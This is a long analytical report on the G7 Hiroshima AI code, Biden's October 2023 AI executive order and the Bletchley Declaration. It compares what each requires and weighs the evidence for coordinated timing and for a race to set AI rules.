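# The G7 Hiroshima AI code and Biden's AI executive order of 30 October 2023: was the timing coordinated, and was it a race to set the rules?

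## What the G7, the United States and the United Kingdom each issued that week

Between 30 October and 2 November 2023, governments published three documents on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mainly the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build such models. The same day, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long list of instructions to US federal agencies that also included a reporting duty for AI companies. Two days later the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a short declaration. The three documents are very different in kind, which affects whether they can be read as one coordinated move or as rival entries in a race to write the rules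 for AI.

The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also takes part in its meetings. The G7 cannot make law. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on generative AI, at the Hiroshima summit that May.

The G7 texts came first. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), dated their release to 30 October, Japan time. That day ended at 11 a.m. in Washington. Biden spoke at the signing ceremony at about 2:50 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), so the code came out nearly four hours earlier, if not more. The Federal Register published the order on 1 November, the day the countries at Bletchley agreed their declaration. On 2 November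 a smaller group of governments met AI companies there to discuss testing.

### The G7's principles and code

The G7 leaders' statement (2023) is about a page long. The leaders welcomed the two attached documents, called on developers to commit to the code, and told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. They also looked forward to the British summit.

The two attachments have the same 11 headings. The shorter one, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, addresses organisations "developing and using" the most advanced systems. The longer one, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, addresses the developers and gives more detail. On testing, for example, the principles recommend methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system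 to find its flaws. The code adds when to test (at several checkpoints, above all before release) and what to look for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking ability, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. On training data, the code is if anything weaker. The principles call for "appropriate transparency of training datasets", while the code only lists transparency among the measures a developer could take.

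The 11 actions fall into four rough groups. Three concern the system's dangers: assess and reduce risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Three concern disclosure: publish reports on what each major new system can and cannot do, share information about incidents with other companies, governments and researchers, and disclose risk-management policies. Another three are technical and cover watermarks or similar marks on AI-generated content, international standards, and safeguards for personal data and copyright. The last two are about where developers should put their effort, which is safety research and "the world's greatest challenges", such as climate change and global health. An outsider could check some of these actions, for example by seeing whether a company has published its red-team results,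 but it is much harder to say what would count as failing to prioritise the world's greatest challenges.

The G7 code has no enforcement mechanism and names no regulator, deadline or penalty. The G7 described it as "voluntary guidance" and hedged many of the actions with "as appropriate" or "where feasible". The drafters wrote in places that organisations "commit" to something, but no organisation had signed the code. In February 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) observed that companies had still not acceded to it as they had to national commitments. The governments promised only to develop proposals for monitoring tools, which later led to a voluntary reporting scheme. They also presented the code as a stopgap for developers to follow while governments worked out "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

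### The executive order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, based on the Constitution and existing statutes. A president cannot use one to spend money that Congress has not approved, and a successor can cancel it with a signature, as Donald Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, closes with the usual provisions that agencies must act within existing law and available funds and that nobody gains a right to sue. Its definition of an agency excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, so Biden could encourage them but not instruct them.

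Most of the order's 36 printed pages therefore concern the government's own work. The Congressional Research Service, in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024), counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. Bommasani and colleagues counted more than 150 requirements, presumably because they divided the same text more finely. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools for testing whether models could help create nuclear, chemical or biological threats. According to the White House's fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), other agencies were to work on watermarking, the screening of synthetic biological material, discrimination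 in housing and the courts, visas for skilled workers, and the government's own use of AI.

Section 4.2 of the order affects private companies most directly. For its reporting requirement, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that gives presidents authority over private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act's powers differ greatly in strength. Title I lets a president compel companies to accept contracts and to serve the government first. Biden used only the power in Title VII to gather information.

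Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register text defines this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if the released product has safeguards.

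A developer would struggle to apply that test to a model that does not exist yet. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order instead used a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at exactly that capacity would reach the general threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological one in under 17 minutes.

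Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected both, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Until NIST wrote its guidelines, the duty covered only the results of testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that ran no tests had no results to report. Nothing in section 4.2 made a release depend on the results. The White House claimed that these measures would "ensure" that AI systems were safe before companies made them public, but a duty to report cannot ensure safety, although it might give officials a warning.

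### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is a statement of shared concern. Its signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and resolved to build a common scientific understanding of the risks. They left each country to make policy according to its own circumstances and laws. All seven G7 members signed, as did the EU, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Kenya and, most notably, China. New Zealand joined a year later. This breadth is the declaration's main achievement and probably one reason it requires so little.

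The meeting of 2 November was narrower and more practical. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments and the EU, but not China, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that someone other than the developer tests new models before and after release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do such work. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the result as an agreement to "state-led testing" before release. That description is generous, because the governments mostly stated what they "plan" to do.

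### What a company with a new model would have faced

Suppose the order is in force, Commerce has issued its reporting requirement, and an American company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations wants to release it next month.

A company that follows the code brings in internal and independent testers, fixes what they find, and publishes a report that includes the red-team results. Public authorities receive further information "as appropriate", and in practice the company decides what is appropriate. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the code beyond any embarrassment that follows, and in October 2023 there was no official list of who had complied.

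The order would have applied to the same company earlier, because the duty to report covers planned training as well as finished models. The company must give its test results to the federal government but need not publish them. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) bars officials from disclosing information that a company supplies in confidence, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. If a company refuses to report, the government can obtain a court order, and anyone who wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a firm able to train such a model, so the prison term and the court order would be stronger deterrents.

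The declaration changes the company's position very little. Its signatories said developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" about dangerous capabilities. They did not specify who should see the results or set any consequence for developers that disclosed nothing. If the company had also attended the session of 2 November, it would have agreed to support independent evaluation of its next model, perhaps by the new British institute. Governments might then have shared the findings with one another, but the company could still have backed out without breaking any law.

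None of the three texts gave any government the power to stop a model's release. According to the UK government, some participants at the Bletchley summit suggested that developers might in certain circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and several thought voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". They left both questions to later summits.

The order imposed the only binding duty, yet that duty would not have made any information public, while companies that followed the unenforceable code would have published a good deal. Bommasani and colleagues offer a rough measure of this difference. They used the 100 indicators from their earlier Foundation Model Transparency Index, each a piece of information that a developer could disclose, such as the sources of its training data or the results of a risk evaluation. They counted how many of these indicators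 each of six government policies covers. The table gives their figures for the code, the order and, for scale, the EU's AI Act.

| Policy | Who receives the information | How the model was built | The model itself | Its use and impact | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code (voluntary) | Public | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| US order (mandatory) | Government | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| EU AI Act (mandatory, not yet published) | Public, firms, government | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |

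These totals measure only the breadth of disclosure. An indicator counts the same whether a company may ignore it or could be prosecuted over it, so the totals do not show that the code was more than twice as strict as the order. The AI Act's total of 30 is based on the text that negotiators settled in December 2023, before its publication. The label "Public" for the code is a simplification, because the code has a clause on sharing information with authorities. Still, the order had the lowest total of the six policies and was the only one to send information to the government alone.

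### Errors about the texts

Some accounts of that week describe the documents incorrectly. *G7 creates a voluntary AI code of conduct*, an article on the news site Inquirer Tech, calls the code "the new law" in its first paragraph, despite its accurate headline. The code was never law in any G7 country. The European Commission called it voluntary in *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) on the day the code came out.

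The number of principles is also easy to confuse. There were 11 in October 2023. In December the G7's digital ministers endorsed a separate document, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which repeats the 11, extends them where relevant to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, and adds a twelfth on responsible use and digital literacy. The code still has 11 actions. The European Commission page probably adds to the confusion, because it is dated 30 October but already lists principles "for all AI actors" as part of the wider framework.

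Biden's order was not the American implementation of the G7 code. The confusion is understandable, because the G7 wrote that different jurisdictions might implement the actions in their own ways, and a binding American measure appeared within hours. But the White House said only that the order's actions "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process, and in the same sentence it said the same of the British summit, India's chairmanship of another AI partnership and discussions at the United Nations. Section 11 of the order, which deals with work abroad, does not mention the code. It directs the State Department to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had already made.

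Those company commitments, which the White House had obtained from July 2023 onwards, better explain why the code and the order overlap so much. Both the commitments, as quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, and the G7 code call for public reports on "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use". The identical wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it suggests that American policy shaped the code before the order existed.

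## How three timetables met in one week, May to October 2023

"Coordinated" timing can be joint or aligned. Timing is joint when governments agree in advance to publish on the same date or in a set order. It is aligned when one government picks its date with another's event in mind, without a joint plan. It is coincidental when each government has its own reasons for its date and would have chosen it anyway. Joint timing should leave evidence, such as an official describing the agreement. To show aligned timing, it is enough to find some sign that the people who set one date were thinking about the other event. Coincidence is hard to prove, and is mostly inferred when a government's own timetable already explains its date.

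The same governments took part in all three efforts, so the fact that officials knew of each other's plans is very weak evidence of either coordination or a race. Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, were two of the seven leaders who issued the G7 statement, and Japan attended the British summit. Evidence about how each government chose its date is more useful.

### The three timetables

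The G7 had a deadline from the start. On 20 May 2023, its leaders told their ministers to hold discussions on generative AI "by the end of this year", according to the mandate reprinted in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministers were to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that already had its own AI principles, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum.

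Japan then drew up a schedule, set out in a one-page chart, the Cabinet Office's *広島AIプロセスの今後の進め方* (2023) (roughly, "next steps for the Hiroshima AI Process"). Ministers would meet online around September and agree an interim report for a video conference of G7 leaders in the autumn. On 9 October Japan would collect outside views at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-sponsored conference in Kyoto. Ministers would meet again in November or December to settle the final results and report them to the leaders.

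The ministers met by video for an hour on 7 September. In the G7 ministers' statement (2023), they listed ten possible principles for developers and promised to present a code to the leaders "for discussion". They left the wider policy framework until the end of the year. The next day Hideki Murai, who led the Japanese government's AI team, told an advisory council that the outline rested on a Japanese proposal and would go to the leaders' meeting planned for autumn (council minutes, Japan's Cabinet Office, *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023).

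G7 representatives agreed the principles in substance at an informal meeting in Kyoto on 9 October, according to Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023). The draft now had an 11th item, on personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had put aside in September for further thought. That day Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the forum that he would hold a video conference of G7 leaders in the autumn to draw up the guidelines and the code, according to Arab News's *G-7 to draw up AI code of conduct this autumn* (2023). The leaders published both texts three weeks later.

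False information and the manipulation of public opinion got less attention in the drafting than might be expected. They topped the list of concerns about generative AI in a Japanese survey of G7 governments, according to Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023), but the principles for developers deal with them mainly through watermarking. A member of the Japanese advisory council complained about this on 7 November, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023).

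Britain's timetable was simpler. Sunak announced the summit in June during a visit to Washington, where he had sought Biden's backing to host it, according to Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). His government did not announce the venue, Bletchley Park, or the dates, 1 and 2 November, until late August.

The US timetable began in July, when seven AI firms gave the White House voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency. Eight more joined in September. The White House also said in July that it was preparing an executive order, but gave no date. The date leaked on 25 October, when Axios published details of an invitation to a White House event on AI on Monday 30 October. Several sources told Axios that officials would announce the order there at 2:30 p.m. The day after the leak, the White House announced that Vice President Kamala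 Harris would travel to Britain from 31 October to 2 November.

### The order and the summit

The best evidence that the timing was aligned concerns Harris's trip. Axios wrote that the White House had "timed" the release just before it. This is weak evidence on its own, since the White House declined to comment and the wording may mean only that the release came shortly before the trip. Politico provided more evidence on 1 November, when Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt cited several officials who said that Harris had pushed the administration to give her announcements to make and "a finished executive order to tout" (reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK*, 2024). Her aides said she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on trips.

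A White House official told Politico that Harris asked in June for a timeline that would get the order done "as fast as possible". Britain had not yet announced dates for the summit, so she was asking for speed and not for a particular week. Her wish to take the order to Britain must have become a deadline later. The officials who spoke to Politico had some interest in a story that gave Harris the credit, but the schedule fits what they said. Biden signed the order on Monday, Harris left on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she gave a speech in London about US action on AI.

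The two governments may have gone further with another American announcement and agreed its timing. At the summit on 1 November, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States would create its own AI safety institute. A British official told Bloomberg News that Washington had informed London of this plan months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy "roll-outs". The plural could include the order, but Bloomberg does not report that the official named it. Both officials were responding to complaints that Washington had upstaged Sunak, so they had a reason to overstate the two governments' cooperation.

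If the British official was right, the timing of the institute was decided jointly. There is no comparable statement about the order, and its timing is better described as aligned, because the White House wanted it signed before Harris left.

### The G7 code and the summit

The G7 leaders' line about the British summit shows that they had it in mind when they published, but not that they chose the date because of it.

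Japan used the summit to promote the Hiroshima process. Kishida spoke about the process and the new statement at the leaders' session on 2 November, according to a government slide of 7 November (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *「広島ＡＩプロセスに関するＧ７首脳声明」の発出*, 2023). He took part by video link (The Japan Times, 2023). *広島AIプロセスの検討状況と今後の進め方* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2023) lists the British summit and a December meeting of the Global Partnership on AI as possible occasions for reaching countries outside the G7. But Japanese officials produced both documents after the code came out, so they don't show whether Japan planned the release around the summit. A government with something new to show will take it to the next big meeting either way.

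I don't think Japan brought the code's publication forward for Bletchley. Japan had always meant to take something to G7 leaders in the autumn, and by September the ministers had settled that this would include a code for developers. The code came out on 30 October. *Access Alert* (2023), by the consultancy Access Partnership, summarised the Japanese plan as ending with a final report to leaders in November or December, but that report was the wider framework. It ran to schedule, with ministers agreeing it on 1 December and leaders discussing it on 6 December.

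The content did change. Under the plan, the leaders were due an interim report in the autumn, but they issued a finished code instead. *G-7 draws up guiding principles for AI developers* (2023), a Jiji news agency report carried by Arab News, says the G7 countries "rushed" to write the developers' guidelines first. It links the hurry to the rapid spread of the technology and does not mention the summit.

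The leaders also seem not to have met for the 30 October statement. On 19 October, Asia News Network still expected them to approve the guidelines at a virtual summit. Yet the Embassy of Japan in the UK's list of the year's G7 events, *G7広島サミット及び関連会合* (2023), includes a leaders' video conference in February but only a leaders' statement on 30 October. In the G7 leaders' statement of 6 December (2023), they wrote that they "met virtually", a phrase missing from the October text. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) describes the December call as a wrap-up of Japan's presidency, with AI on the agenda alongside Ukraine, the Middle East and climate.

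Japan does not appear to have explained why a written statement replaced the autumn call. One possible reason is the Bletchley summit, because officials can finish a text by a fixed date more easily than they can get seven leaders on a call. Another is the war that began with the Hamas attack on 7 October, since a leaders' call devoted to AI would have looked odd that month. Both reasons are guesses. It is plausible that the code and the summit were timed to coincide, but Japan's own plan for the autumn explains the date about as well, and Japan drew up that plan before September, possibly before Britain had announced its dates.

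### The G7 code and the order

The code and the order came out on the same day, but no available source documents an agreement to time them that way. There is less evidence of planning for this pair than for any other.

The closest evidence of a link comes from Germany. *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (Table.Media, 30 October 2023) reported, citing government circles, that the G7 had agreed on the code while Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York. He had gone there to coordinate the next steps on AI with the Americans. German and American officials were therefore discussing AI policy in person at about the time the G7 settled the code. They may well have talked about Biden's order, though the report does not mention it.

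The White House's fact sheet mentioned the Hiroshima process only in passing, and ministers in Tokyo treated the order as a parallel development. In written remarks included in an advisory council's minutes of 7 November, Yasutoshi Nishimura, the economy minister, listed the order, the British summit and the Hiroshima process as examples of a worldwide debate. Murai cited the order as one reason for Japan to go a step further. Neither mentioned a joint plan, though a government would be unlikely to reveal one in published minutes.

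A better reason to suspect coordination is how much the texts have in common. The US State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) states that the United States "internationalized and expanded on" the companies' voluntary commitments through the G7 process, which would explain the overlap. Green's *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (2023) records that a White House official told reporters during the Bletchley summit that Harris would cite the G7 code as an example of American leadership. The wording that the code shares with the commitments partly supports the American claim.

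Other governments could also claim part of the authorship. Murai had credited a Japanese proposal, and on 30 October he called the guidelines a "great achievement" for Japan as chair. The introduction to the code's Japanese version, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *高度な AIシステムを開発する組織向けの広島プロセス国際行動規範*, presents the list of actions as building on the OECD's AI principles. The ministers had also worked in September from an OECD report on the risks of generative AI. And the EU and the United States had talked since late May of drafting a voluntary code together, before companies made their July commitments. These accounts are compatible, because Japan could have based its proposal on the American commitments and the OECD principles, and negotiated it with Europeans who already wanted a code.

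The overlap between the G7 code and the American commitments is weak evidence about the choice of 30 October, because the texts would have been just as similar if the leaders had published in mid-November. The ten draft principles of 7 September already included requests for developers to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", guard against insider threats and work on watermarking. The shared language was therefore in the draft more than seven weeks before 30 October. At that point, neither the code nor the order had a public release date.

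Two announcements can also fall on the same day because both are timed to precede the same event. Suppose the G7 and the White House each wanted to publish in the five working days before the Bletchley summit, from Wednesday 25 to Tuesday 31 October, and each independently picked a day at random. They would have picked the same day one time in five, and more often if both tended to finish late. The real choices were not random, but the example shows why a shared date is weak evidence of a joint plan when both sides were working towards the same summit.

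The dates also match less closely than they seem to. Washington was 13 hours behind Tokyo that week, so it was already 31 October in Japan when the signing event began.

| Moment | Washington | London | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiji's report of the G7 statement, at the latest | 6:10 a.m., 30 October | 10:10 a.m., 30 October | 7:10 p.m., 30 October |
| End of 30 October in Japan | 11:00 a.m., 30 October | 3:00 p.m., 30 October | Midnight |
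| Scheduled start of the signing event | 2:30 p.m., 30 October | 6:30 p.m., 30 October | 3:30 a.m., 31 October |

The first row relies on the 10:10 time stamp of the Jiji report on the Arab News site, which could be Japanese time or GMT. The table uses GMT, the later of the two. If the stamp is right, the G7 statement was public more than eight hours before the signing event was due to start.

The order can also be dated by the White House's fact sheet, which bears a date but no hour. If staff released it before 11 a.m., the two announcements fell on the same day in both capitals. But the G7 and the White House did not launch the code and the signed order together. The G7 leaders also did not use their statement to draw attention to the order, although Biden was one of them and the press had reported his plans five days earlier.

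## How the week was read: rivalry, leadership and a race to set norms

Many commentators that autumn saw the week's announcements as a contest, but they disagreed about who was competing and for what. Some thought Washington had upstaged London. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, saw governments hurrying to set AI rules before others did. Others were thinking of the rivalry between the United States and China. Talk of a "Western race to set AI norms" combines these claims, but each needs its own evidence because any of them could be true without the others.

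### Washington and London

Sunak wanted the summit to establish Britain as a leader on AI safety, and the week before, he announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute. On the summit's opening day, Raimondo announced an American one, and Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London, 50 miles from Bletchley Park. Bloomberg News reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing "insensitive".

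Several journalists took the same view. In the Politico article reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project, Daniels and Manancourt called the speech "a raw show of U.S. power". In GZERO's *Did the US steal the UK’s AI thunder?*, Nover wrote that Biden had stolen some of it, because the order gave people more to study than the summit's declaration did. Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, had already made a similar point in the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety*. He said the order did not necessarily fit Britain's aims for the summit, and noted that the White House had mentioned the summit under the heading "advancing American leadership abroad".

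The two governments also differed over what AI safety meant. Britain had focused the summit on the most advanced models and the catastrophes they might cause. Harris, in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argued for a wider definition that covered the "full spectrum" of risk. She described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition, and asked whether these harms were not "existential" for them. Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, replied that people were overstating the difference between short-term and long-term risks.

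Harris also said the administration intended its domestic AI policies to "serve as a model for global policy". Her aides were blunter, saying to Politico that one of her goals was to tell other countries, including Britain, that the American approach should be their blueprint.

The British government denied that any of this was a problem. Asked whether Washington had upstaged him, Sunak told Politico's podcast, "I think actually the opposite", and said he was pleased that the Americans had chosen that moment for the speech and the order. A Downing Street source told The Independent, in *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI*, "It's all part of it." Ingram's *The world grapples with how to regulate artificial intelligence* reports that a British official had told Politico before the speech that it would show the summit was a "real focal point" for regulation.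 The next day, Harris said that Sunak had "shown great leadership", according to Green.

The compliments are weak evidence, because politicians say such things whether or not they are annoyed. The arrangements behind the visit are better evidence. In 2026 Sunak recalled in the *Tools and Weapons* episode *AI's Mythos Moment* that Biden had backed Britain as host when they met in Washington and said the administration would send the vice president. A host who wants such a senior guest can expect her to bring announcements. An American official had also told Bloomberg that the US was working closely with Britain on the summit.

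Harris's team competed for attention by choosing a separate venue, and Bloomberg reported that they were pleased with the result. There is much less evidence that this damaged the summit. Daniels and Manancourt emphasised American power, but they also described the declaration as a diplomatic coup for Britain. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, judged that Sunak had reason to consider the event a success, though voters were unlikely to notice. Sunak may have been hoping to impress voters, because his party was far behind in the polls and faced an election by January 2025. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told Nover that Sunak needed the summit to "project success at home".

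British ministers sounded competitive too. Midway through the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that new government-funded computing would "cement our place as a world-leader in AI safety", which ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* called "unmistakably the language of competition". But Britain could not compete on equal terms. Its AI industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, according to Bloomberg, less than a tenth of the American figure. Britain was also at a disadvantage, according to Politico, because AI companies worked with its testers voluntarily, while Biden's order would oblige them to give information to Washington.

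### Smuha's race to AI regulation

Smuha made her claim about rules on 15 November 2023 in *Biden, Bletchley, and the emerging international law of AI*, published on Verfassungsblog. She began with the timing of Biden's order, which she found more interesting than its substance. Biden issued it four days after negotiators had met on the Council of Europe's planned AI treaty, on the same day as the G7 code, two days before the Bletchley summit, and a few days before a UN committee adopted a draft resolution on autonomous weapons.

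From this list Smuha argued that each of these forums wanted to be a place where governments shape international AI rules, and that their activity pushed each country to adopt its own position "before others do so for them". Governments wanted to regulate because they were worried about real harms, thought people would not use a technology they distrusted, and hoped for a first-mover advantage. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, China had adopted binding rules from 2022, and Canada had proposed a law, so in Smuha's view the United States "could not lag behind". To her, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and then the order "seemed like an attempt to catch up". She concluded that the United States had "effectively claimed back leadership", even though the order covered little new ground and its requirements were far weaker than those planned in the EU.

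The idea of a race to AI regulation comes from Smuha's earlier paper, *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’* (2021), which explains the first-mover advantage with two countries. Suppose country A requires safety tests for every AI system sold there. Its companies learn to comply. Companies in country B that export to A also have to pay for the tests, while competitors that sell only in B do not. The exporters therefore lobby B's government to adopt the same requirement. If they succeed, the rest of B's companies must catch up with competitors in A that have already absorbed the cost.

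This only works if A has a large market that is open to foreign companies, as Smuha noted. The exporters could lobby A to weaken its rules instead. The EU's data protection law is the model case of rules spreading this way, since many countries passed similar laws, partly so that their companies could serve European consumers.

Neither text of 30 October created that kind of leverage. No company had to follow the G7 code to sell anything. The order's reporting duty applied to developers of very large models, most of them American, and was not a condition for selling those models in the United States. A European exporter therefore had little reason to ask its own government for a matching rule. The AI Act, which would bind anyone selling into the European market, fits the mechanism far better.

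The order could still have spread by imitation. Dev Saxena of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nover that its principles and tactics "could spill over globally" because the United States led in the technology. It could also have spread through technical standards. Smuha's 2021 paper describes international standards bodies as battlegrounds where governments push their home-grown standards, and it names NIST, which was to write testing guidelines under the order. This kind of influence depends less on being first than on having rules that other countries want to copy.

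### Timing and stated aims

Smuha's case that Washington wanted to lead does not depend on dates. She quoted the White House's stated goal of "advancing American leadership abroad", and officials said much the same all week. *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023), issued on 26 October, said that Harris's trip would advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI. At the signing ceremony, Harris said that America could build global consensus "in a way that no other country can", according to a Financial Times column reposted by Today in the Markets. A White House background note for the London speech, included in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023), said that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and present American measures as a model.

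These statements show that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead, but not that it was trying to publish first. The best evidence of haste is still Harris's request in June that the order be finished as fast as possible, and the officials who described that request did not mention issuing rules before another government did.

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the summit "we will compete as nations", Bloomberg reported, but the quotation is weaker evidence of a race than it looks. Bloomberg also reported that she called for countries to work together, and her prepared speech emphasised cooperation. According to *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, she planned to say that "even as nations compete vigorously" they must look for global solutions. She also planned to recall how the superpowers had cooperated over nuclear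 weapons, and to promise a formal partnership with the British institute. She may have departed from her script, but neither version mentions competition over rules.

The claim that the United States was catching up is reasonable, though it rests mostly on the order of events. Robert Manning of the Stimson Center was among those who shared it. In The Hill's *Biden is making strides in AI governance but still playing catch-up* (2023), he wrote that the order was "not coincidentally" released on the eve of the summit and would "leapfrog" the United States to the front. But Manning also gave a domestic reason for the delay: Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI or data privacy, and the White House had stepped in. A president in that position might have signed the same order without any foreign competitor.

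The list of nearby dates is the weakest part of Smuha's case, because the United States took part in nearly everything on it. Biden was one of the leaders who issued the G7 code, American diplomats were negotiating the Council of Europe treaty, and the United States signed the Bletchley declaration. It could hardly have been pre-empting a code it was issuing itself. At most, the dates suggest that the United States wanted a domestic measure in place when it met the other governments, which fits the evidence about Harris's trip.

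Other AI events took place that week too. Miller (2023), in *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!*, called it a "busier-than-usual week" and listed the order and the code alongside a Senate hearing on AI and work and two closed-door Senate forums. Stickings (2023), in *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks*, reported that Germany, France and Italy announced on Monday 30 October that they would work together on AI. Smuha's list omits this announcement. So many governments were active that autumn that an announcement on almost any date would have fallen close to another.

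In *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, James Lewis, Emily Benson and Michael Frank called AI rules a "crowded space" in which most guidelines "say more or less the same thing". They thought the G7 process aligned with the order. Miller likewise described the order as meant to complement the code. If that is right, the two texts were not competing to set the rules.

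Smuha could accept much of this. In her 2021 paper, she found that governments were converging on similar principles while competing for leadership inside the organisations that wrote them. She also doubted that the conditions for healthy regulatory competition existed, because, for example, companies could not easily compare countries' rules or relocate, and a country might neglect harms that fell mainly on foreigners. Her theory therefore does not predict that governments will avoid joint texts, which makes it more realistic but harder to test. If publishing alone counts as racing, and publishing with others counts as racing inside the group, a joint code and a national order on the same day cannot count against the theory.

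In *The U.S. Plans to ‘Lead the Way’ on Global AI Policy* (2024), Raul and Mushka, two lawyers at Sidley Austin, suggested a more specific motive for the American ambition. They argued that Washington had let the EU set the rules on data privacy and did not want to repeat this with AI. They pointed out that the order's deadlines were so short that many of its requirements would apply before those of the AI Act. This is the best argument that there was a race in the ordinary sense, with the US trying to set rules first. But a president facing an election about a year away would also be likely to set short deadlines, and Raul and Mushka themselves saw a "multilateral mindset" in American policy.

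### Whether leading on rules would help

People who used the language of sport or racing did not always mean a race to regulate. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told VentureBeat that she and her colleagues had begun jokingly calling the week the "World Cup" of AI policy because they were so busy. It was the reporter who asked whether the United States could win. Hickok thought it could and should, because the world needed models based on "human rights and democratic values", and she welcomed the order for that reason. She added that AI governance was "not a national thing".

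Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the order would backfire. He called it "shooting ourselves in the foot as the race gets underway", meaning the race to build AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was worried about the same race, but he wanted Congress to add legislation quickly because other countries were "gaining on us".

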